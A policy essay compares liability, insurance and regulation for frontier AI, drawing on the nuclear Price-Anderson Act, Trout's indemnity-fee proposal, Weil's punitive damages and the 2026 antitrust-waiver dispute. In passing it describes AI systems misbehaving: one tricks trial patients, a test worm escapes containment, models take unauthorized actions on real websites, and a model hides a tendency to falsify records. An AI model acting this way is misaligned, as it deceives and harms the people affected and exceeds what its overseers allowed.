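In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies, but insurers could not offer enough cover for a major accident. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, describes what followed. Power companies and their equipment suppliers indicated that they would probably stay out of the industry unless Congress limited their liability. Congress wanted both the reactors and a way for victims to collect. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped liability for an accident at $560 million, about $5 billion in 2019 money. The plant's insurers would pay the first $60 million and the federal government the other $500 million.

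Many states had no strict liability for nuclear accidents, so Congress amended the law in 1966 to make operators give up most of their defenses once regulators declared an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". Victims then had to prove only their injury, its cost and the link to the radiation. Trout's Critical AI Occurrence would serve much the same purpose.

In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's share with the industry's money. If an accident cost more than the plant's insurance covered, the owner of every large reactor in the country would pay up to $5 million per reactor. When the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor in November 1982, this pool reached $400 million. Together with $160 million of private insurance, it covered the whole $560 million, and the government's share fell to zero.

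The sums are now much larger. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, each site carries $500 million of private insurance, for which the owner of a single reactor pays about $1.1 million a year on average. American Nuclear Insurers, the only pool of companies that sells this cover, applies the $500 million limit over the lifetime of the site. If damages exceeded that amount, the owners of 95 reactors would each pay up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a 5% surcharge if the money still ran short. Together, the two layers provide at most about $16.3 billion, which is also the cap on the industry's liability.

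If an accident at one plant did $10 billion of damage to the public, the plant's insurers would pay the first $500 million, and the owners of the 95 reactors would pay the remaining $9.5 billion, or $100 million per reactor. The owner of the ruined plant would contribute the same $100 million as the owner of a reactor 2,000 miles away, and a company with ten reactors would owe $1 billion. Owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), so collecting the money would take a little over four years.

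If the accident did $50 billion of damage instead, the pool would run out.

| Source of payment | $10 billion accident | $50 billion accident |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers of the damaged plant | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Owners of all 95 reactors | $9.5 billion | $15.8 billion |
| No one, unless Congress acts | $0 | $33.7 billion |

Congress has promised to consider further relief in such a case, but the Act does not specify where the money would come from. Some AI proposals misstate this. For example, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), an industry report, describes Price-Anderson as a scheme in which the government pays whatever exceeds the private layers. The government did cover large reactors under the 1957 Act, and it still covers some smaller ones and the contractors who run federal nuclear sites. But it guarantees nothing above the cap for a large commercial reactor today.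 An AI law with a guaranteed state layer would therefore be closer to the 1957 Act than to the current one.

No US accident has exhausted a plant's own insurance, so the owners' pool has never paid out. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 cost insurers about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The Fukushima disaster in 2011 caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar accident involving three reactors at one US site would be capped at $47.8 billion. Price-Anderson is good evidence that a cap can bring investors and insurers into an industry they would otherwise avoid, but much weaker evidence of how the scheme would cope with a catastrophe.

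### Adapting the pool to AI

A pool of 95 reactors can raise $15 billion by collecting at most $158 million from each. With only a handful of frontier developers, each would have to promise far more. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, accepts this and proposes that when a developer can't pay for a catastrophe, the other frontier developers should pay the rest. A formula would set their shares according to how risky each one is, using inputs such as computing power and AI revenue. If a developer with $100 billion caused $150 billion of harm and had four equally risky rivals, each rival would owe $12.5 billion.

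Friedman hopes that this would make competitors watch each other and share safety tools, since one company's mistake could cost them all. To avoid making developers more reckless by having rivals pay for their accidents, Friedman would charge the rivals only after the responsible developer has spent everything it has. That developer would be no better off than under ordinary liability, but its rivals would have a reason to stop it from being reckless. Friedman concedes that the plan does little if courts rarely find developers liable.

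Other proposals include government cover. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) combines compulsory private insurance with an industry pool for recurring, smaller losses and federal reinsurance for extreme ones. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that Congress prepare a federal layer that would pay only after insurers and the industry had paid. It cites a rough proposal in which private insurance covers roughly the first $500 million and an industry pool covers the next few tens of billions.

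CSIS also warns Congress to define the trigger carefully. After a 2017 cyberattack, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought for years over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to a claim of about $1.4 billion. The phrase "easily could have caused" in Trout's definition would invite a similar dispute, because the parties would have to argue about a disaster that didn't happen.

Trout has also revised the plan. In the 2025 article on regulation by insurance, Trout recommends compulsory cover only for catastrophic risks, ideally from a single specialized insurer that the developers own together. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owned. Trout still favors exclusive liability. In September 2026, Trout, Rune Kvist and Dattani proposed a jointly owned insurer that would also enforce safety standards and review incidents, in *Bootstrapping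 Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*.

### The state as insurer of last resort

Some harms would exceed any cap that private insurers could support. Anthropic warned in its October 2026 share-offering filing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

The companion paper argues that the government already carries this risk, because it could not credibly refuse to help the victims of a major disaster or to rescue a critical industry. Trout proposes that the government charge for the risk by requiring every developer that trains a model above a certain size to join a government indemnity program and pay a fee for each training run. Size would be measured by "effective compute", the number of calculations used in training multiplied by a factor for how efficient the algorithms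 are.

The fee is meant to reflect the risk, which the government's nuclear fees did not. The NRC multiplied a plant's maximum power output by a fixed number, so an operator could reduce its fee only by building a smaller reactor. For AI, a government agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do, and a survey of experts would supply the probabilities. Those experts would include the developers, who know things about their own models that officials do not.

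Developers pay the fees, so they have a reason to understate the danger. To get honest answers, Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Suppose the agency asks experts whether a model of a given size has more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a certain disaster within five years. Each expert answers yes or no and also predicts how many of the others will say yes. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted:

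*information score = log₂(actual share giving that answer / predicted share)*

If 30% of experts say yes and the average prediction was that 15% would, everyone who said yes scores 1. Everyone who said no scores about −0.28, because 70% said no, against an average prediction of 85%. Experts also earn a reward for accurate predictions.

The method works because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who believes the answer is yes will expect more people to say yes than the rest of the group predicts, so she expects to earn most by saying yes. This holds only if she thinks most of the others are answering honestly too. Trout would therefore have independent experts far outnumber developers. The agency could also leave out a developer's own answers when it set that developer's fee. The developer could then affect only its rivals' fees, so it would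 have no reason to play down the risk unless the companies colluded. Trout would fine collusion heavily and pay whistleblowers.

The scoring rewards experts for reporting what they believe, and their beliefs could still be wrong. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

The fees would help pay for safety research. Trout would distribute the money through quadratic financing, a formula by Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl that favors projects with many backers. If developers contribute *c₁*, *c₂* and so on to a project, its total budget is:

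*(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²*

If one developer gives a project $4 million, the formula sets the total at $4 million and the state adds nothing. If four developers give $1 million each, the total is $16 million and the state adds $12 million. A safety tool that every developer needs would attract many contributions, even though no company could profit much from paying for it alone.

Money spent on research cannot compensate victims, so taxpayers would have to cover most of a very large loss. After human extinction, no state would be left to pay anyone. Trout recognizes this and says the scheme can also be seen as a tax on dangerous activity.

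### Who pays, how much, and when

Weil would have the liable companies and their insurers pay all the damages. Trout would have the developer's insurer pay up to the cap and the state pay the rest. A Price-Anderson law for AI might also rule out punitive damages, which are Weil's main tool. The nuclear Act prohibits them in at least some cases, and courts disagree about whether the ban covers every operator with a government indemnity agreement.

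How much a developer pays depends on whether the state's fee comes with the cap. The table uses the earlier example of a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, whose developer can pay at most $100 billion. It shows what the developer would expect to pay for that risk under different rules, and how much the developer would save by buying a $1 billion safeguard that halves the risk. It assumes a $200 billion cap, full insurance up to the cap and accurate prices.

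| Rule | Expected payment | Saving from the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | $100 million | $50 million |
| Cap with compulsory insurance | $200 million | $100 million |
| Cap, insurance and a state fee based on this developer's risk | $10,000 million | $5,000 million |
| Cap, insurance and a state fee based only on computing power | $10,000 million | $100 million |
| Weil's punitive damages for near misses | $10,000 million | $5,000 million |

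The cap and insurance double the developer's incentive to buy the safeguard, but it would still decline. It would buy the safeguard if it also paid a fee based on its own risk. A fee based only on computing power costs just as much but has almost no effect on this decision, because the developer pays the same fee with or without the safeguard. Weil sees the same flaw in taxing models by size. Trout recommends setting the fee by effective compute but also mentions individualized fees, which the proposal needs to reward one developer for being more careful than another.

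The two schemes also differ in what a developer learns before an accident. Under Trout's, the agency would publish the fee scale every year, so a company would know the fee before it started training. It could also learn from the survey questions which dangers worried the government. Under Weil's, the developer has to guess what juries will decide after a near miss, although its insurer's premium would give some warning. Trout thinks this signal would be so noisy that companies might rather invest in lawyers than in safety. Trout also notes that near misses with the right connection to a catastrophe may be hard to find, and the state fee does not depend on them. But a jury would have an actual failure to examine, whereas the survey might collect only opinions.

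### Whether a cap subsidizes risk

Critics of Price-Anderson call it an unjustified subsidy, because reactor owners do not have to insure against the worst accidents. For AI, *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) raises the concern that state-backed compensation would leave the public to bear the losses while developers keep the profits. It adds that countries might compete to offer developers the weakest rules.

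Supporters of the nuclear scheme reply that it gives victims a reliable source of money, which an ordinary lawsuit against a bankrupt company would not. The Three Mile Island accident partly supports their argument. Insurers quickly advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes, but litigation continued until 2003.

Trout replies to the subsidy objection that a cap above what a developer could pay saves the developer nothing. This works for the developer with $5 billion but not for Google, whose parent company is worth trillions. A $200 billion cap would reduce what Google stood to lose, so the law would need a higher cap for richer developers. Even with the smaller company, the public would carry the risk above the cap, and the developer would pay for that risk only if charged a fee that reflects it.

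Supporters can also point out that Price-Anderson has made the government a modest profit, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. But the government earned that money during decades without a catastrophe, so the profit doesn't show that the fees would have covered one. Besides fees, the government can ask for measures such as better security and more disclosure in return for its backing. Reactors also need a licence from the NRC, and Trout does not present liability and insurance as a full substitute for regulation.

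Trout would write an expiry date into the indemnity program, or make developers take on more of the risk as insurers learned to price it. The Price-Anderson Act also had an expiry date, but Congress has repeatedly extended the Act, most recently in 2024, and it now runs until the end of 2065.

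## Liability beside regulation or instead of it

The owner of an American reactor must carry liability insurance and hold a licence from the NRC. People who write about frontier AI disagree about whether it needs both liability and regulation and, if so, which should have the larger role. In May 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues favoured regulation for the larger role, and Weil replied in August that it should go to liability. In September 2026 several people in and around the Trump administration argued that existing liability law makes new AI rules unnecessary.

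### Tort law as a gap-filler

If van der Merwe and colleagues had to choose between a regulatory agency and the tort system, they would probably choose the agency. But the United States had hardly any regulation of frontier AI when they wrote, and they could not tell when Congress would pass some. Until then, they argued, ordinary tort suits could deter some carelessness. In one of their examples, a company's researchers ask a new model to write a computer worm to see whether it can. The worm escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. The owners could sue the company for poor containment without any new statute.

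Some proposals would keep tort law in place after an agency began regulating AI. Suppose the agency requires developers to test each model for knowledge of biological weapons. A developer that skips the test risks a fine. If someone then uses the model in an attack, the skipped test is also strong evidence of negligence in the victims' lawsuits. This added legal risk matters most when officials can't easily check which developers ran the test. A developer that did run it could still lose if its competitors routinely did more, because courts usually treat obeying regulations as necessary but not sufficient for reasonable care. Lobbyists may also find it harder to sway courts in fifty states than a single agency, although business groups have long pressed legislatures to limit tort claims.

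Lawsuits alone would not be enough, in their view. A suit can take years, sometimes decades, and most viable claims settle before judgment, so judges get few chances to define reasonable care for a frontier model. Someone whose bank password was stolen with an AI tool may never learn that AI was involved. Voters misled by a flood of fake news would struggle to bring a claim at all. After a disaster that killed thousands, a judge might limit the company's liability simply because the sum was so enormous. The experts who could explain the technology to a jury often have professional or social ties to the developers.

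Negligence law can also reward a developer for knowing less. Suppose an engineer suspects that a model could help someone make a nerve agent and asks for $2 million to find out. If the company funds the study and then releases the model with imperfect safeguards, the victims' lawyers will show the results to a jury. If it refuses, they will have less evidence. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues thought a statute might fix this by requiring developers to investigate, or by making them strictly liable for certain risks. By 2026 Ramakrishnan, one of the three, thought that no change to the liability rules would adequately solve the problem. He calls liability on its own "in certain respects perverse", because society depends on the developers themselves to discover what their models can do. He wants officials or independent experts to have the power to make sure that developers investigate.

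### Liability as the centerpiece

Weil argues that liability charges developers directly for the risk they impose on other people. A safety rule instead requires particular precautions, so the officials who write it must know which ones work. Weil doubts that they can know this, since even the developers do not know how to make a very capable system reliably safe.

Suppose a monitoring technique would cost $30 million to develop and would prevent $50 million of expected harm. A regulator can't require it before someone has invented it. Under negligence, a jury would be unlikely to blame a developer for lacking something that no competitor had either. A strictly liable developer would expect to save $50 million in damages by inventing it. Weil thinks a rule adds little for precautions that everyone already knows are worthwhile, because a developer that expects to pay for accidents would probably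 take them anyway.

He proposes punitive damages for harms too large to pay for, and illustrates them with the clinical trial in which an AI system tricks patients into taking part. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Divided among the patients, that would give each $20 million in punitive damages, or 200 times their compensation, far beyond the ratios the Supreme Court has favored.

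A sceptic will ask how a jury could arrive at 0.2%. Weil replies that a regulator needs the same number to decide how strict to be, and needs it before any system has failed. The jury has a failure to study. This helps less than it seems to, because under Weil's formula the accident can draw attention to a danger but should not change its probability. The jury would have a better list of dangers than the regulator had, but would still have to guess at most of the probabilities.

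Strict liability partly solves the problem of the study that nobody wants to pay for. In the nerve-agent case, the victims could win without proving carelessness, so the developer would gain no defense by staying ignorant and would lose a chance to prevent the attack. Punitive damages, however, depend on what the developer knew or should have known, so a damning study could still increase them. A developer that avoided the study would be counting on the jury being unable to work out what the study would have found.

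Weil also disagrees with van der Merwe and colleagues about how to handle the benefits AI brings to people who don't pay for it. They worry that strict liability would make developers hold back too much, since a developer pays for all the harm but collects only some of the benefit. Weil would rather subsidize the benefits through grants, tax credits and prizes than let developers off part of the harm. This works if officials can identify the useful projects, which takes some of the foresight that Weil doubts they have about safety.

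Weil is harsher about the Price-Anderson Act. He writes that nuclear regulation has almost entirely stifled new reactors since Congress strengthened it in 1974, and that engineers at least knew how to make a reactor safe. A cap on AI liability would shift to the public the risk he most wants developers to bear. Weil reads van der Merwe and colleagues as offering the Act as a model, but they mention it mainly as an example of Congress rewriting liability for one industry. His criticism applies much better to Trout's plan.

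Both sides are open to combining liability with regulation. Van der Merwe and colleagues think strict liability deserves study for some situations. Weil would require developers to carry insurance before release unless they had raised enough capital to insure themselves, and he admits that this is "a bit of a hybrid". A legislature with time for only one bill would still have to choose between founding an agency and rewriting the liability rules. Rewriting the rules would be the better choice if dangerous models tend to cause small accidents first, but an agency would be better if developers can prevent the small accidents and leave the large danger in place.

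### What Weil would add

In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) names several problems that lawsuits would not solve. One is a race between labs, since victims could not sue a lab for provoking its rivals into carelessness. In his reply to van der Merwe and colleagues, Weil suggests that antitrust exemptions and international agreements might slow such races, and that the release of model weights may need some direct regulation.

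Weil would use other tools to fill the gaps that liability leaves. He would support safety research with prizes and public money. An American who wins a judgment against a foreign developer may collect nothing if the developer has no assets in the United States, so Weil would like a treaty under which countries, above all the United States and China, enforce each other's judgments. He doubts they would sign one. Few developers could keep out a foreign state's hackers by themselves, so he would accept security rules for frontier models together with direct government help.

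Liability would also do little if a state took over the leading labs, because the law shields many governments from lawsuits. For that case Weil points to research on AI systems that refuse to break the law even when an official tells them to.

The antitrust exemption became the most controversial of these additions. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and an agreement to develop AI more slowly looks a lot like an agreement to limit output. When Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated pause in 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned that antitrust law might prevent it.

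### The September 2026 dispute over a liability shield

That June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that politics was moving far more slowly than AI. He wanted mandatory tests for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the plan.

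The essay also asked the federal government for a "narrow waiver" of antitrust law to cover certain safety conversations between companies. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need such a waiver, and Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

On September 14 David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the alarm was turning into a panic and that developers were responsible for making their technology safe (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee that the labs were asking for a liability exemption and that Congress should refuse. He said that holding the creators liable was the best guarantee of safety and that the labs should not get "a blank check on liability". *Treasury's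 Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (Bracken, 2026) reports his remarks alongside what the companies had requested.

Bessent had confused an antitrust waiver with immunity from liability for harm. The waiver would protect the labs from lawsuits accusing them of collusion, but it would not stop a family from suing over a death. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, described the request correctly on September 17, when he objected to an "antitrust exemption" and said that Congress should make the companies liable instead. Bessent's suspicion had some basis, since OpenAI had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm from AI, but Amodei's September proposal contained no such limit.

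By September 20 four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute. Their complaint relies on the companies' public statements as evidence of an agreement to slow AI down.

Bessent repeated his position on CNBC on September 21. Alarm had grown by then, partly because Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at no more than 10%. Bessent said the government would not relieve labs of liability when their own staff talked about such odds, and that the labs could slow down whenever they liked (Pringle 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*).

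Liability does least in Bessent's example, human extinction. Nobody could sue afterward, so keeping today's law in place gives a developer no reason to reduce that risk. His point about slowing down is true of each lab separately, but a lab that slows alone may lose its customers to the others. Weil says liability can't stop that kind of race. Bessent has a better argument when he warns that the largest labs could capture their regulators and use the rules against smaller competitors. Hawley similarly said in 2023 that agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they oversee.

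The labs say they want rules. Altman told Fortune that it would be "insane" not to have governments put guardrails around AI. In November, Amodei (2026) listed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, none of which is a liability waiver: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the pace of frontier development.

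Van der Merwe and colleagues had already advised against a broad shield like Section 230. They were wary even of a shield limited to developers who follow certain standards, because those developers would have less reason to exceed the standards, and the standards would become fixed while the science was still at an early stage. They agree with Bessent at least in opposing a blanket shield.

### Existing law in place of new rules

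Sacks and the investor Joe Lonsdale opposed a shield and also treated liability as a reason not to regulate. Sacks circulated an interview in which Lonsdale made that case. Kessler (2026), in *The Real AI Fear*, a column for *The Wall Street Journal*, defended a similar view with an example from driving. BMW and Mercedes paused plans for cars that let drivers take their eyes off the road and went back to systems that require constant attention. Kessler thinks this was because a court would probably blame the carmaker for a crash in an eyes-off car, but blame the driver if the system required attention. The companies gave cost as their reason, so his explanation is a guess. Even if he is right, Germany had to approve the cars before the companies could offer them, so the example comes from a market that has both liability and rules.

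Lyons (2025) had already argued, in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, that the general law of harmful conduct covers AI and that special penalties for AI would discourage people from using it. But Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas, who also opposed new state rules, thought it was too early to rely on existing tort law while the norms of AI were still forming, according to a rebuttal published by LawAI, a legal research institute.

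The administration itself soon went beyond lawsuits. On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unauthorized actions on real websites, a new White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force warned developers to disclose such incidents immediately and remedy any harm. It said it would not tolerate delay but did not specify a penalty. *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that legal experts doubt existing cybersecurity and product liability laws are strong enough to enforce the warning. A duty to report incidents is the kind of rule regulators write. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, another administration initiative, advocated steps similar to Amodei's proposal for evaluators inside the companies.

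The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had objected to the either-or choice on September 17. *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (Marcus, 2026) supports liability but argues that commercial aviation, which has both, would not be safe without regulation. Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, added the examples of cars, drugs and financial services. In all of them, she wrote, the government sets standards, verifies compliance and investigates incidents, and companies are liable both for breaking the rules and for the harm they do. Regulation also means that an inspector may find a cracked part before a plane takes off, rather than leaving a jury to make the airline pay after a crash.

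Marcus had made the same case to Hawley at a Senate hearing in May 2023. Hawley asked why Congress did not simply let people sue, and suggested that the threat of a $100 billion lawsuit would get a company's attention. Marcus answered that litigation can take a decade or more and that nobody knew how existing laws applied to AI. By 2026 Hawley wanted both liability and regulation.

Weil said that regulators can write good rules for reactors because engineers know what makes them safe, and he would probably say the same about aircraft. That may be a reason to doubt Marcus's comparison, but it does not support Sacks's reliance on existing law. A jury deciding a negligence case also has to know what a careful developer would have done, and if nobody knows, existing law is as poorly placed as an agency to set the standard.

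The word "liability" therefore covers quite different policies.

| | Liability as gap-filler | Liability as centerpiece | Existing liability law only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for harm from AI | Negligence, perhaps strict liability in some cases | Strict liability | Whatever courts apply now, mostly negligence |
| Punitive damages | Perhaps clearer rules for reckless conduct | For near misses, without proof of recklessness | Existing rules |
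| Compulsory insurance | Worth studying | Yes, with more cover for more dangerous models | None |
| Safety rules before release | The main control | Some, to cover the gaps | No new ones |

The developer in the earlier example could halve its catastrophic risk by spending $1 billion on a safeguard. Under existing law the safeguard would save it far less than that, and nothing if a jury would have accepted its current tests as reasonable care. The punitive damages Weil proposes would make the safeguard worth buying. The agency that van der Merwe and colleagues prefer could order the developer to install it, but only if the agency's staff knew it existed.

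## The case against new liability law

Bessent and Sacks defended existing liability law against a waiver they thought the labs wanted. The technology industry's trade groups also defend existing law, but mainly against stricter rules. They made their fullest objections in Rhode Island, where a House committee was considering HB 8052, a bill to make AI developers strictly liable for some injuries. The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026), which includes chambers of commerce and the state's bankers, sent the committee a short letter. A few days later, in April, TechNet (2026), an association of about 100 technology companies, sent a longer one.

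### Whether strict liability rewards care

TechNet argues that developers have no incentive to invest in safety if they must pay for harm no matter how careful they were. It would rather have courts consider whether the developer acted reasonably.

That version of the argument is wrong because, as economists point out, a strictly liable developer pays less in damages if it causes fewer accidents. Suppose $3 million of testing would cut the chance of a $200 million accident from 4% to 2%. The developer would run the tests because they would reduce its expected damages by $4 million, from $8 million to $4 million.

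But this answer assumes that the developer pays for every accident it causes. TechNet argues separately that victims will struggle to trace an injury to a particular decision by the developer, because what a model does depends on its training data, later fine-tuning, the user's prompts and the software around it. If victims proved their case only half the time, a strictly liable developer would save only $2 million in damages by spending $3 million on tests, so it would skip them. Under negligence, it would run the tests, because it would owe nothing if a jury accepted them as reasonable care but would still expect to pay $4 million if it skipped them.

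| Rule | Expected cost without tests | Expected cost with tests | Does the developer test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, victims always prove their case | $8 million | $7 million | Yes |
| Strict liability, victims prove it half the time | $4 million | $5 million | No |
| Negligence, jury expects the tests, victims prove causation half the time | $4 million | $3 million | Yes |
| Negligence, jury does not expect the tests | $0 | $3 million | No |

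The middle two rows also describe a developer that believes the accident is half as likely as it is. Ramakrishnan's argument about developers that can't pay for the harm they cause works in much the same way. So TechNet has a good case for negligence where victims often fail to prove who hurt them or developers are too optimistic, provided juries know which precautions to expect. Its case is weakest in the last row, because juries may not know which precautions to expect for the newest models.

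Bryan Choi, a professor of law and computer science, prefers negligence for another reason. He argues in a 2024 article, summarized in Slashdot's *Can AI Developers Be Held Liable for Negligence?*, that negligence makes courts look at the people who design, test and maintain an AI system, whom most safety proposals ignore in favour of the technology. This is an advantage if victims can find out what those people did. The Future of Life Institute (2026) thinks they usually can't, because a few labs hold the evidence.

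In product liability, a jury can sometimes infer a defect from the way a product failed, even if the claimant can't identify the faulty part. Ramakrishnan wants courts to apply a similar "malfunction doctrine" in negligence cases about AI models. This would ease victims' burden of proof without making a careful developer pay for all the harm its model causes.

### Whether AI is too ordinary for strict liability

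TechNet says that the law typically reserves strict liability for inherently dangerous activities, and that a technology used in nearly every part of the economy is not one of them. A nurse who uses a chatbot to draft a letter, for example, is not doing anything like blasting. Judges would probably agree, because activities in common use are excluded from this kind of strict liability, but legislatures do not have to follow that rule. Strict liability also does not always require an inherently dangerous activity, since a bottler is strictly liable for injuries caused by a cracked bottle.

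A legislature can also limit strict liability to certain harms and leave ordinary uses alone. LawAI recommended that Congress adopt strict liability for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical and similar weapons. Ordinary law would still apply to a mistake in the nurse's letter. TechNet's objection is much stronger against HB 8052, which covered far more than mass-casualty events.

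Some opponents distrust any rule written for one technology. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) finds that breakthroughs from the printing press to ChatGPT have caused wonder, then fear, then legislation. In Dickinson's account, the resulting rules protect established firms, discourage experiments and replace old legal principles with brittle new ones. A liability rule limited to the largest models would at least put its costs on the established firms, although a startup that caught up with them would face the same costs with less money to cover them.

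In the Foundation for American Innovation's *How Should AI Liability Work*, Dean Ball observes that new technologies have often grown where the law limited lawsuits. His examples are COVID vaccines, SpaceX launches, cell towers, the internet and software in general. The pattern is real, but it doesn't show that limited liability caused the growth, and some of the limits came with conditions. For example, a rocket company needs a federal licence and must show it can pay for injuries to the public.

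Lobbyists also say strict liability would hold the United States back in its race with China, according to De Vynck's *Washington Post* article *Who takes responsibility for AI?* How much this matters depends on how many releases strict liability would delay, and for how long. Weil expects few long delays, but nobody has the data to settle the question.

### What developers can see and control

The Rhode Island Business Coalition's main argument is that whoever controls a step should be responsible for it. A typical product contains several models from different teams. The company that deploys it knows the customers and can monitor what happens, while the original developer may never deal with a user.

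If that startup connected a sound model to the wrong database and sent patients false bills, the coalition's principle would make the startup responsible, which seems right. But if the underlying model had a hidden tendency to falsify records when it could not finish a task, the same principle would make the developer responsible, because the students could not retrain the model and probably could not detect the problem. The Future of Life Institute complains that developers use contracts to shift responsibility onto small companies that can neither test nor fix the model. HB 8052 partly addressed the coalition's concern, since by TechNet's own account the developer would not be strictly liable if the user or an intermediary had been negligent.

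Jack Solowey of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made the argument about users in the context of securities law. His *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations* criticized the FAIRR Act, a bill that would hold AI providers responsible when their customers broke securities law. Negligence law requires that the harm was foreseeable, which Solowey takes to mean that it would have made sense for the defendant to act in a way that prevented it. He argues that blaming toolmakers without applying that test is bad economics as well as bad law.

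Solowey's test works for a case in which a trader uses a chatbot to write a misleading advertisement, because the developer could hardly have known about it. It doesn't protect a developer that foresaw the danger. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, told Illinois senators in April 2026 that at least three leading companies had disclosed that their models might meaningfully help novices build biological weapons (Cutinello (2026), in *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*). An attack with such a weapon would be foreseeable in the ordinary sense of the word.

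AI executives told the *Washington Post* that they keep improving safety but can't always stop people from manipulating chatbots. That is a fair defense against a claim of negligence. But it is also close to the law's reason for imposing strict liability on blasting, which is that reasonable care can't eliminate the danger.

### Open-weight models and insurance

TechNet's warning about open-weight models is probably its strongest. A developer that publishes its weights can't monitor users, withdraw the model or repair it. In testimony on an earlier Rhode Island bill, TechNet (2025) predicted that "ruinous downstream liability" would end the release of large open models. The 2026 letter says more cautiously that strict liability would significantly discourage their release.

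Suppose a free model would bring $500 million in benefits, with $20 million going to the developer, and cause $100 million in expected harm. Society would gain $400 million from its release, but a strictly liable developer would expect to lose $80 million and so would keep the model private. Under negligence, a careful developer would publish it. But if the expected harm were $2 billion, society would be better off without the release, and negligence might still allow it. The argument against strict liability therefore works for open models with modest risks but not for very dangerous ones.

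Lawmakers could exempt smaller developers with a threshold. In 2025 TechNet called a $100 million threshold for covered models arbitrary and likely to go out of date. In 2026 it objected that a new bill defined developers too broadly because it included people who fine-tune an existing model. Both objections may be justified, but a law that excludes those people needs a cutoff of some kind, and any cutoff can be called arbitrary.

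TechNet also says that open-ended liability is hard to predict or insure against. It objects partly to vague drafting, and it recommends defenses for developers that took reasonable care, matched the state of the art or followed a recognized safety framework. Those defenses would make developers' costs easier to predict by leaving more of the losses with victims. But people living near a disaster can predict its cost no better than insurers can, and they have less money to absorb it. Unpredictability is a better argument for Trout's cap on liability, with compulsory insurance and state cover, than for leaving the harm uncompensated.

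Some opponents object even to negligence liability. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) attacked the AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill that would, among other things, make developers liable for failing to take reasonable care. Bethany Abbate of the Software and Information Industry Association told the Illinois hearing that treating AI as a product would be harmful, and that liability for the ideas it produces would violate the First Amendment. The First Amendment objection could matter in a case about a chatbot's advice, but it is much harder to apply to a model that breaks into a company's servers.

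### Liability shields

Some people who worry about lawsuits have proposed that the law protect developers from some claims if they disclose more or submit to checks. Lawmakers tried three versions of this in 2025 and 2026.

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), or RISE Act, in June 2025. It would protect developers from liability when a "learned professional", such as a doctor, lawyer or engineer, uses their product to serve a client and the product makes an error. The developer would have to publish a model card, which describes the model's training data, testing and limitations, and a model specification, which includes the instructions that shape its behaviour. It would also have to explain known failures to professionals. The protection would not cover recklessness or willful misconduct,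 and the act would override state law on the claims it covers. A developer would lose protection if it failed to update its documents within 30 days of finding a serious new fault and that failure to update caused harm.

Senator Lummis argued that current rules expose developers to legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly, and that differing state standards discourage investment (Lummis's office, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*). PYMNTS pointed out that her bill is narrower than the proposed moratorium on state AI laws because it covers only professional use and attaches conditions.

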